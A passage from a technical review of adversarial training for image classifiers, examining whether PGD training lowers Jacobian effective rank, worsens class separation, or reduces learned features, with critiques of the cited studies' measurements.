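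Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it within an ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the altered image chose the same new digit.

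At a budget of 0.3, which is standard for MNIST, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the researcher on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. For the images that people now labelled differently at a budget of 0.3, a standard network's predictions matched the new labels 33% of the time, while the predictions of a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. On clean digits, both networks matched people's labels 99% of the time. The results on the relabelled images come from a few dozen images at most.

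Training with larger budgets made networks agree with people less often on such images. Even budgets below 0.1 made them agree less often than the standard network did.

A network with mathematically proven robustness can still have this problem. One published network had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits at that budget, it predicted the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now showed a different digit.

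Such a network can still do well on the ordinary test set because the digits in MNIST are neatly centred and few are ambiguous. It can rely on regularities that hold in this dataset but don't define the digits. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, even under perturbations of up to 0.4.

The MNIST budgets are much larger than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the size of the effect may not carry over to photographs. However, Bartoldson and colleagues' human study suggests that the problem exists there too. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and note that some defences aim for robustness at 32/255.

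Adding small rotations and shifts to the attack during training made the MNIST networks agree with people more often on the altered digits. But at large budgets, they still did worse than a network with no adversarial training.

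## Does it reduce the number of input directions that matter?

PGD training makes a network respond less strongly to small input changes, but there is little direct evidence that it makes the network respond to fewer directions. The two effects are separate. If training divided every singular value of the Jacobian by ten, the network would be ten times less sensitive, but each direction would matter as much as before relative to the others.

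### Measures of effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It counts a direction with a tiny singular value the same as one with a huge singular value, so researchers use measures of effective rank that give weak directions less weight. Write σ₁, σ₂, … for the singular values, from largest to smallest, and s₁, s₂, … for their squares. Three common measures are

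stable rank = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / s₁,

participation ratio = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …),

entropy effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

Each measure equals k for a matrix with k equal nonzero singular values and the rest zero, and multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change the measure's value. The table starts with a matrix whose squared singular values are 90, 5 and 5, then shows two ways of shrinking it.

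| Squared singular values | Squared Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 5, 5 | 100 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.34 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 90, 0, 0 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the largest value from 90 to 5 lowers the squared norm from 100 to 15 but raises all three measures to 3. If we instead remove the two small values, the norm also falls, but all three measures fall to 1. So we can't infer anything about a Jacobian's rank from a drop in its norm.

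The measures also give different values for the same matrix. The entropy effective rank of the first matrix is about twice its participation ratio, mainly because it uses the singular values themselves, while the participation ratio squares them, which makes small values count for less. Results from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same formula.

### Three different matrices

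Papers on adversarial examples use "low-rank" to describe at least three things: the Jacobian at one image, the gradients of many images taken together, and a perturbation viewed as a grid of pixels.

The Jacobian of the class scores has one row per class, so its rank at any image cannot exceed the number of classes. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, use this limit to argue that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. To first order, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that lifts a rival class level with the correct one is

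δ = m w / ‖w‖₂²,

where m is the gap between the two scores and w is the rival's row of the Jacobian minus the correct class's row. This perturbation lies in the space spanned by the Jacobian's rows, which has at most ten dimensions for CIFAR-10. In fact at most nine directions can affect the prediction to first order, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

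The limit holds for every ten-class network, however it was trained, so it can't be used to identify what adversarial training changes. It also applies to only one point at a time, and the Jacobian can change between PGD steps, so a perturbation built up over several steps may not stay within one ten-dimensional space. Under an ℓ∞ budget, even a single step usually leaves that space, because PGD moves along the gradient's signs rather than the gradient itself.

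Pooling gradients from many images shows which directions the images share. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes the usual construction, which scales each image's gradient to length one and stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix. Earlier studies had found that the leading singular directions of this matrix contain successful perturbations. The first direction alone can supply a universal perturbation, one pattern that fools the network on many images. Bell's *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) decomposes a different set of gradients, which measure how the prediction for a test image depends on the pixels of the training images. Bell measures input dimension by the number of components needed to explain the variation in these gradients.

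The rank of the pooled gradients can rise while the rank at each example stays the same. In Shah and colleagues' ten-input problem, the network that adds up the first five inputs has the same gradient for every example, so its pooled gradients have rank one. The robust network's gradient is nonzero only on whichever of the five inputs carries the label, so its pooled gradients have rank five. Both networks have one sensitive direction at each example.

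Each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 perturbation is also a 32 × 32 grid of numbers, and the rank of this grid measures how regular the pattern looks. Vertical stripes have rank one because every row is the same. A change to a single pixel also has rank one, yet the 1,024 possible single-pixel changes span every direction in that channel. A network could therefore be vulnerable only to rank-one patterns and still have many sensitive directions. And if a network had only one sensitive direction, attacking it would require a full-rank perturbation if that direction looked like random noise.

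### PGD and the largest singular value

Roth and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, PGD training amounts to a penalty on the largest singular value of the Jacobian J. The proof relies on power iteration, a standard method for finding that value. The method starts with a random input vector v, computes Jv, multiplies the result by Jᵀ, rescales it to length one and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. If the squares are 90, 5 and 5 and the three parts start equal, the first is 18 times as large as each of the others after one round and 324 times after two.

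A PGD step works similarly. The forward pass computes the scores, which the perturbation δ has changed by about Jδ, and the backward pass multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores by Jᵀ. The two procedures become identical when

- the attack maximises the norm of the change in the scores, instead of the cross-entropy loss;
- no ReLU unit switches on or off within the budget, so J is the same throughout;
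- the step size goes to infinity, so that each step replaces the previous perturbation entirely.

If both norms are ℓ2, training against this attack is equivalent to penalising σ₁. With other combinations of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the penalty is on the matching operator norm, the largest output change that an input change of size one can cause.

Ordinary PGD training doesn't satisfy these conditions. Roth and colleagues found that the second one holds approximately in their PGD-trained network, where the Jacobian predicted the network's response well across the training budget. They measured absolute error, however, and a test of relative error by Szymkowiak and colleagues, on other networks, failed at much shorter distances. The choice of loss is a bigger obstacle. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient always pushes the scores in the same direction, up for the wrong class and down for the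 right one. If J is also constant, the input gradient never changes direction, so PGD does not perform power iteration.

Even where the equivalence holds, it doesn't imply that fewer directions matter. A penalty that reduced σ₁ without changing the other singular values would raise the effective rank, for example by changing the singular values from (90, 5, 5) to (5, 5, 5).

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and computed all the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian at 200 test images and their attacked versions. PGD training lowered the singular values substantially. A direct penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value, σ₁, at each training image also lowered them substantially, and it made the network as robust as PGD training did at the same clean accuracy. A penalty on the largest singular value of each weight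 matrix had almost no effect on the Jacobian. In both standard and robust networks, adversarial perturbations lined up most closely with the leading singular directions.

Roth and colleagues give the singular value spectra before and after adversarial training, but not their effective rank. Lower singular values could mean that the number of important directions fell, rose or stayed the same, depending on how much the large values fell in proportion to the small ones.

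### Removing seven directions from an attack

A small subspace can contain much of what makes a perturbation harmful. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, find such a subspace without computing input gradients. At each ReLU layer, they take the difference between the values before and after the ReLU, then map it back to the input through the transposed weights of the earlier layers, skipping the ReLUs. Each ReLU layer yields one input direction. Their MNIST network has seven ReLU layers, including four used to rewrite its pooling steps, so the method gives seven directions in a 784-dimensional input space. These directions differ from image to image.

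AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 10% of each image's ℓ2 norm, fooled a standard network on 28.01% of the test digits. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions, the success rate fell by about two thirds, to 9.20%. Removing the part that lay in a random seven-dimensional subspace lowered it only to 25.42%.

Seven directions out of 784 is less surprising than it sounds, because removing the ten-dimensional space spanned by the Jacobian's rows would eliminate the entire first-order effect of any attack on any ten-class network. The seven directions are also not the most harmful ones. Perturbations along one of them at a time fooled the network on 7.79% of the digits, even at up to three times the budget, compared with 1.88% for random directions. This test used a standard network, so it can't show whether adversarial training changes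 the number of directions that matter.

Johnson and Rim then trained a network to resist changes of this kind. Each ReLU layer also gives a direction in the space of scores, and their penalty discourages changes in the prediction when the scores move along that direction. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the attack budget as a share of the image's length.

| Budget | Standard | Without input gradients | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
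|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD training at small budgets, but at 0.02 the standard network is less than half a point behind, so there is hardly any robustness to gain. The result at 0.10 is more informative, because there the penalty achieves about three quarters of the improvement that 40-step PGD training does, and an epoch takes 12.7 seconds instead of 110.5. The penalty also made the penalised vectors about a hundred times shorter, which is a change in their size, not their number. All the experiments used MNIST, and the penalised network was chosen from 25 training runs because it did best on validation data.

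### Low-rank perturbation images

Two studies that treated perturbations as pixel grids included adversarially trained networks. In one of them, *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) built a version of PGD that writes each colour channel of the perturbation as the product of two thin matrices, which caps the channel's rank. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using one standard network, four robust networks and 5,000 images for each dataset.

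At the same ℓ2 length, the capped attack was nearly as strong as ordinary PGD. With a cap of 10% of full rank, or about three for CIFAR-10, it left the standard network with 8.0% accuracy, compared with 1.8% under ordinary PGD. A robust network from Rice and colleagues had 75.2% accuracy under the capped attack and 69.8% under ordinary PGD. With a cap of half the full rank, every robust network's accuracy was within four percentage points of its accuracy under ordinary PGD. Regular patterns are therefore enough to fool both standard and robust networks.

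Savostianova and colleagues also report that low-rank attacks are much stronger than ordinary PGD when both have the same nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. In this comparison, the attack with the 10% cap reduced the Rice network's accuracy to 50.8%. But a low-rank perturbation can have a larger ℓ2 norm for the same nuclear norm, which could account for much of the advantage. If the nonzero singular values within each perturbation are equal, a rank-3 pattern has about 3.3 times the ℓ2 norm of a rank-32 pattern with the same nuclear norm.

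Liu and colleagues compared the singular values of 1,000 images before and after an attack. On ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero, and the changes were even more concentrated around zero for an adversarially trained network. They conclude that perturbations are low-rank and that adversarial training makes networks resist changes in sensitive directions.

This measure can't establish the rank of a perturbation, though. Suppose an image is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (100, 0) and (0, 100), and the perturbation has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The perturbation has full rank, but adding it raises both of the image's singular values only from 100 to 100.005. The comparison between training methods is also weak because the adversarially trained network, a WideResNet-50, had a different architecture from all the standard networks.

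### Low-rank weights

The claim that adversarial training lowers rank comes mostly from measurements of weight matrices, and these measurements conflict. In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) continued training two small standard networks on PGD examples with a budget of 0.05. One was an MNIST digit classifier with five hidden layers of 20 units, and the other was a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Langenberg and colleagues measured effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm, which is √k rather than k for a matrix with k equal nonzero singular values.

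On MNIST, PGD training lowered the effective rank of some layers, most clearly the first. In the convolutional network, the effective rank of the second layer fell only slightly. Langenberg and colleagues concluded that adversarial training leads to low-rank, sparse weights and that such weights make networks more robust. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites their work for both claims.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, found that neither claim held for larger networks. They used the same measure on ResNet-18 with seven-step PGD training. They also raised or lowered the rank of the weights late in training and tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

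| ResNet-18, PGD-trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank unchanged | 79.37% | 35.38% |
| Rank raised | 80.00% | 35.55% |
| Rank lowered | 78.34% | 33.68% |

Lowering the rank reduced robust accuracy by 1.7 points, while raising the rank made almost no difference. The pattern was similar in a version of the network without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. In standard networks, however, raising the rank lowered accuracy at a budget of 1/255 from 31.98% to 22.01%.

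Low-rank weights may even make a network more vulnerable. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue that such weights concentrate a layer's strength in a few directions that attackers can exploit. For a given Frobenius norm, the largest singular value is greater when fewer directions share the layer's strength. They found that this vulnerability persists under adversarial training. Langenberg and colleagues had made networks more robust by penalising the nuclear norm, but the gain may have come from smaller or sparser weights, because that penalty shrinks the weights as well as lowering their rank, and they combined it with penalties for sparsity.

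The stable ranks of the weight matrices don't determine how many input directions matter, because the network's Jacobian is a product of those matrices, with rows set to zero wherever a ReLU unit is off. Suppose one layer multiplies two inputs by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 10. Each layer has a stable rank of 1.01, but together they multiply both inputs by 10, which gives a stable rank of 2.

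### What a direct measurement would need

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, measured the effective rank of the Jacobians of 26 vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. They applied the participation ratio formula to the singular values without squaring them, which would give 1.95 instead of 1.23 for the first matrix in the opening example. The effective ranks ranged from 14.1 to 29.9. Encoders with a higher effective rank tended to be better at matching images by the arrangement of their shapes when the colours differed, with a correlation of 0.69. None of the encoders they list was adversarially trained.

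In their results on noise images, the average effective rank fell from 30.9 in untrained networks to 18.4 after training, and it fell for every encoder. Comparing a PGD-trained network only with its own untrained state could therefore easily make this general effect of training look like an effect of PGD.

A decisive experiment would instead train the same architecture on the same images with standard training and with PGD at several budgets, repeating each run with different random seeds. It would compute all the singular values at the same test images and report several measures of effective rank alongside the Frobenius norm. It would measure the rank of pooled gradients separately, using the same number of images for each network, because that rank can't exceed the number of images.

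The answer also depends on which of the network's outputs is measured. On CIFAR-10, at most nine directions can affect the class probabilities at any image, which leaves little room for a reduction. A dataset with 100 or 1,000 classes would leave more. A hidden layer has more outputs, but its effective rank depends partly on arbitrary scaling. For example, multiplying one ReLU unit's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on it by ten doesn't change the class scores, but it can make one direction dominate the hidden layer's Jacobian.

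The experiment should also test whether the directions it counts matter to an attacker. Researchers could do this by running Johnson and Rim's removal test on both networks, using each network's leading singular directions and, as a control, random subspaces of the same size. The attack budgets would have to differ so that both networks start with the same attack success rate. If PGD training reduces the number of directions that matter, removing a few of them should protect the robust network more than the standard one.

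## Can sensitivity fall while the classes become less separated inside the network?

A network that barely responds to small changes in an image may also respond weakly to the differences between a cat and a dog. In *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, for example, Rajput (2026) reports that PGD training made a small image classifier about twelve times less sensitive than standard training did. But on unaltered images, each class was more spread out inside the network relative to the distances between classes.

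### The class-layout score

Rajput measures separation in the embedding, with the ratio

class-layout score = mean distance between two images of the same class / mean distance between class centres.

A lower score means the classes are tighter relative to the distance between their centres. Suppose the embeddings of one class are (0, 0) and (0, 2), and those of another are (4, 0) and (4, 2). Images of the same class are 2 apart and the centres are 4 apart, so the score is 0.5. If training shrinks these distances to 0.4 and 0.5, the score rises to 0.8. All the points have moved closer together, but the classes are less distinct. Dividing every coordinate by the same number would leave the score at 0.5.

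Classes can be easy to tell apart even when the score is high, because the score counts variation in every direction, including those unrelated to the class. Suppose two classes form Gaussian clouds with a variance of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and their centres are 10 apart. Two members of the same class are typically √200, or about 14.1, apart, which gives a score of 1.41. But each centre is five standard deviations from the halfway point, so assigning each point to the nearest centre gives the wrong class only about three times in ten million.

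### The experiment

Rajput trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five ways:

- standard training;
- PGD training, with 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255;
- virtual adversarial training (VAT), which perturbs each image to change the network's own prediction as much as possible, without using the label;
- training on each image and a copy with Gaussian noise;
- feature matching, which also uses noisy copies and penalises the distance between the features of an image and those of its copy.

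The table gives the Frobenius norm of the embedding's Jacobian, the layout score on clean images, and the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the features from the last transformer block.

| Training | Jacobian norm | Layout score | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.58 | 1.093 | 68.20% |
| PGD | 2.99 | 1.353 | 67.30% |
| VAT | 5.01 | 1.276 | 78.75% |
| Noisy copies | 13.09 | 1.074 | 78.65% |
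| Feature matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 79.55% |

The PGD network had the smallest Jacobian and the worst layout score. Its first two figures are averages over three random seeds, while the other methods had one run each. The standard deviation of PGD's layout score was 0.020. The gap of 0.26 between PGD and standard training is 13 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance unless standard training varies far more from run to run.

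The last column shows that a linear classifier could read the class from the PGD network's features almost as well as from the standard network's. VAT also had a worse layout score than standard training, but a linear classifier was ten points more accurate on VAT's features than on the standard network's. The layout score is therefore a better measure of how spread out the classes are than of how easily a classifier can separate them.

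Rajput also computed the layout score after adding Gaussian noise to the images.

| Noise standard deviation | Standard | PGD | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.093 | 1.353 | 0.904 |
| 0.05 | 1.215 | 1.372 | 0.946 |
| 0.10 | 1.584 | 1.461 | 1.050 |
| 0.15 | 2.053 | 1.648 | 1.150 |
| 0.20 | 2.468 | 1.892 | 1.305 |

On clean images, the PGD network separates the classes less well than the standard network, but noise damages its separation less, and by a noise level of 0.1 it scores better. At 0.2, the standard network's score (higher is worse) is 126% higher than on clean images, while the PGD network's is 40% higher.

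A network can also lower its Jacobian norm just by shrinking its embedding and enlarging its final weights. Rajput found the final layer about equally steep under standard training and feature matching, but did not report this check for PGD, so rescaling may explain part of the twelvefold fall. It can't explain the noise results, because the layout score doesn't depend on scale.

### Does PGD move the sensitivity elsewhere?

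Rajput's explanation starts from a theorem about standard training. Suppose the label is s + ρn plus random noise, where s is the signal and n is a nuisance, a pattern that helps predict the training labels but may be unreliable once the network is in use. With squared error, the best prediction changes by ρ whenever n changes by 1. If the network's final stage can magnify a change in the embedding by at most a factor of L, the embedding must change with n at a rate of at least ρ/L, which is 0.3 for ρ = 0.6 and L = 2. A network that didn't use n would have an extra squared error of ρ², or 0.36.

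The theorem covers a linear problem with Gaussian inputs, and Rajput acknowledges that its bound is hundreds to thousands of times too loose for the vision transformer. Rajput argues that PGD training must also leave the network sensitive to the nuisance n, because ignoring it would still incur a penalty of ρ². On this account, PGD suppresses sensitivity only along the attacked direction, so the sensitivity ends up in other directions. Random noise perturbs all directions, so it would reveal this sensitivity.

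The first step fails because it leaves out the extra error that relying on n causes during an attack. Suppose the label is 0.1n plus noise of variance 1, n itself has variance 1, and the attacker can shift n by up to 0.5. Predicting 0.1n gives a worst-case squared error of 1.08, while always predicting zero gives 1.01. The best linear predictor under this attack gives n no weight. The same happens in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, where adversarial training gives the weak features no weight.

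The second step relies on an isotropy index, which for a unit direction w is

A(w) = average of ‖J‖_F² / average of ‖Jw‖₂².

The index for a direction w is the total squared sensitivity divided by the squared sensitivity along w. It equals 1 only if the network responds to no direction except w. According to the appendix proof, PGD brings the sensitivity along the attacked direction close to zero, which drives the index for that direction towards 1. But by the formula, lowering the sensitivity along one direction raises its index if the other sensitivities stay the same. For example, if the squared sensitivities along three perpendicular directions are 90, 5 and 5, the index for the first direction is 100/90, or about 1.11. Cutting the 90 to 1 raises the index to 11/1, or 11, and it would grow without limit as the sensitivity along that direction approached zero.

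As evidence for the predicted fall, Rajput cites a different ratio, which drops from about 32 for the standard network to 2.2 for the PGD network. This ratio is the Jacobian norm divided by the layout score (34.58/1.093 and 2.99/1.353), so it contains no information about directions and falls because the norm fell.

The size of that fall also makes it unlikely that sensitivity just moved to other directions. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared sensitivities along any complete set of perpendicular directions, and it dropped by a factor of more than 130. If PGD training had suppressed only one direction at each image, that direction would have had to account for over 99% of the total. In the standard network, Rajput estimated that the leading nuisance direction accounted for only 1.5% of the embedding's movement under noise, and the leading 50 for 26%. These directions were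 the same for all images, so the direction attacked at a single image could account for a larger share. Still, PGD training probably suppressed many directions.

The remaining sensitivity could nonetheless be concentrated in fewer input directions than before. Checking this requires the singular values of the Jacobian, but Rajput reports only the Frobenius norm for the PGD network, so the experiment doesn't show whether PGD training lowers the effective rank.

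### A simpler explanation

The earlier example with two Gaussian classes shows sensitivity falling while the classes become less separated. If we treat the classifier's score as a one-dimensional embedding, adversarial training shortens its gradient from 30.02 to 0.58 but worsens the class-layout score from 0.18 to 0.48.

The classes become less separated in this classifier because training cuts the weight on the second input, which is precise but fragile. Leftover sensitivity in other directions can't be the cause, since the classifier is sensitive in only one direction. A deep network could likewise lose precise but fragile features, but nobody has tested whether that happened in Rajput's vision transformer.

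Some of the gap may also be specific to that network. Standard training gave it only about 70% clean accuracy, far below what is usual on CIFAR-10, and adding noisy copies raised this by ten points. Rajput's CIFAR-10 experiment also left out TRADES, which matters because TRADES and PGD training arrange the classes very differently.

### Neural collapse

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes standard training that continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. The embeddings of each class move towards a single point, and these points spread out until they are equally far from their common centre and separated by equal angles. With ten classes, the angle is about 96°. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) defines the collapse using the variance within classes relative to the distance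 between class means, a measure similar to the layout score. Both measures would be zero if the collapse were complete.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether the classes also collapse under PGD training. They trained two convolutional networks for 400 epochs, with ten attack steps at 8/255, until the networks classified all the attacked training images correctly. The classes collapsed for both clean and attacked training images, and the two sets of class centres coincided. The attacked images stayed somewhat more scattered around the centres than the clean ones. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

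In the standard networks, an attack moved an image's embedding away from the centre of its own class until it pointed in almost the same direction as the centre of a wrong class. After PGD training, the embeddings of attacked training images stayed near the correct centre.

PGD training can therefore produce very tight classes, which seems to contradict Rajput's result. The difference may depend on which images are measured. On test images, even standard networks don't collapse, and Su and colleagues found that robustly trained networks were further from collapse than standard ones. This fits Yang and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy was much higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Loose classes on new images may be another symptom of poor generalisation.

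TRADES produced no collapse even on the training images. Both parts of its loss approached zero, but the spread within classes remained roughly ten times as large as after PGD training, and the class centres never reached equal angles. A network can therefore resist attacks on its training images without its classes collapsing, and Rajput's result for PGD may not hold for other kinds of adversarial training.

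Su and colleagues also found that the classes tighten gradually from layer to layer in both kinds of network, but more slowly after PGD training. In the standard networks, attacked images were as tightly grouped as clean ones in the early layers and became scattered only in later layers. Assigning each attacked image to the nearest class centre in an early layer gave about 40% accuracy, although the full network misclassified all of these images. But the attack targeted the full network, and one aimed at the early-layer classifier would probably lower that figure.

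### Other evidence from test images

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability*, compared the features of CIFAR-10 test images in ResNet-18 networks. After standard training, clean images formed well-separated groups by class. After adversarial training with PGD, TRADES or MART, the groups were looser and overlapped more. This agrees with Rajput's finding on a different architecture, but the evidence is two-dimensional t-SNE maps. t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances, so the maps don't reliably measure how much looser the groups are.

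They then added a term to the training loss that pulls together the features of images from the same class, including attacked copies, and pushes different classes apart. If poor separation between classes had caused much of the loss in clean accuracy, this should have recovered some of it. Clean accuracy instead fell, from 84.3% to 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.5% to 90.0% on SVHN. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.3% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.1% to 45.9% on SVHN. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a related method that removes from an image's features the part that lies along its nearest neighbour from another class.

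Another way to measure separation is to list an image's nearest neighbours in the embedding and count how far down the list the first image of another class appears. If it appears near the top for most images of a class, the class is fractured, meaning other classes lie between its parts. *k\* Distribution* (2023) reports that adversarially trained networks tend to have more fractured classes than their standard counterparts.

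Kotyan, Chen and Vargas (2024), in *Linking Robustness and Generalization*, applied the measure to the models on RobustBench and found that classes were less fractured in models with higher clean and robust accuracy. This comparison is among robust models, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. The best of these models are also larger and trained on more data, either of which could improve the layout. Even so, the CIFAR-100 models had on average 94 fractured classes out of 100. The paper's comparison between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 models is unusable, because the ℓ∞ models have more fractured classes but a lower average measure of fracturing.

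### Robust features on new tasks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that a robust network can be a good starting point for other tasks, which suggests that adversarial training doesn't simply make features worse. They took ImageNet classifiers trained with and without ℓ2 adversarial training and adapted them to 12 other image datasets. In one test, they kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. In the other, they continued training the whole network on the new task, using ordinary images. The table shows accuracy on five of the datasets.

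| Dataset | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | Whole network: standard | Whole network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

With fixed features, the robust networks were more accurate on all 12 datasets, by 0.06 to 21 points, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Training the whole network reduced most of these differences, as one would expect when the starting features can change. The robust networks had one advantage, because Salman and colleagues chose the best perturbation budget for each dataset. They made that choice using separate training runs from the ones they report, so they could not just pick a lucky run.

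Among networks trained with the same ℓ2 budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10, and the relationship was closer than among standard networks. Salman and colleagues suggest that robustness improves the features but the resulting loss of accuracy makes them worse, so the best budget depends on the task.

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, while most other datasets did best with budgets about ten times smaller. CIFAR images have to be enlarged to ImageNet size, which spreads each original pixel over many new ones, so the enlarged images have no fine detail. To test whether this explains the difference, the researchers shrank the images in all the datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The datasets then responded to the budget in much the same way. Large budgets seem to help most when a task depends on coarse patterns, and a network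 trained with a large budget may have lost the fine detail needed to tell similar aircraft apart.

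## Does it make a network learn fewer features?

PGD training changes which features a network learns, but it doesn't always reduce their number. In small models that only have to copy their inputs, adversarial training makes the network drop features. In image classifiers, researchers have found both decreases and increases, depending on the number of classes, the width of the network and how they counted features. Losing features that help tell classes apart would also make the class layout worse.

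### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if

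average of [ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0,

which means that it still tends to agree with the label after the worst perturbation in the allowed set S. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem are non-robust, for instance, and the reliable one is robust.

To find out whether photographs contain both kinds, Ilyas and colleagues built new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. One version kept mainly the features that a PGD-trained network uses. For each image x, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps, until the PGD-trained network's last hidden layer gave almost the same output for it as for x. They gave the new image x's label. Its other patterns came from the random starting image, so they were unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the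 standard way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the PGD-trained one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| PGD, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the PGD network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

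Changing the images was therefore enough to make standard training produce a fairly robust network, though one much less robust than the PGD-trained network.

The other experiment tested whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues added a small perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, to each image to make a standard network assign it to a different class, then labeled the image with that class. A picture that clearly shows a dog might be labeled "cat", so the labels look wrong to a person. When they chose the new classes at random, a network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

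The perturbations might also have added a little robust evidence for the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that this can account for a small amount of the accuracy. Their second version of the experiment avoids this by always moving the label to the next class in the list. The robust features of a dog then always go with the same wrong label, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing on ordinary images, but the trained network still classified 43.7% of those images correctly.

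The main objection is that not all adversarial examples come from non-robust features. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a network trained on images perturbed this way learns nothing useful about ordinary images. Some perturbations therefore exploit quirks of a single network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

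### How training can favour robust features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove for a simplified kind of image that adversarial training shifts a network from non-robust to robust features. Each image is made of patches. A few contain a strong pattern that identifies the class, like a cat's ear, and many contain a weak one, like a faint texture. The attacker can erase a weak pattern but not a strong one. The network has two layers and uses a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero.

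Early in training, the network's weight A on the strong pattern and its weight B on the weak pattern grow roughly as

growth of A ∝ A² × (sum of the cubed strengths of the strong patches),

growth of B ∝ B² × (sum of the cubed strengths of the weak patches).

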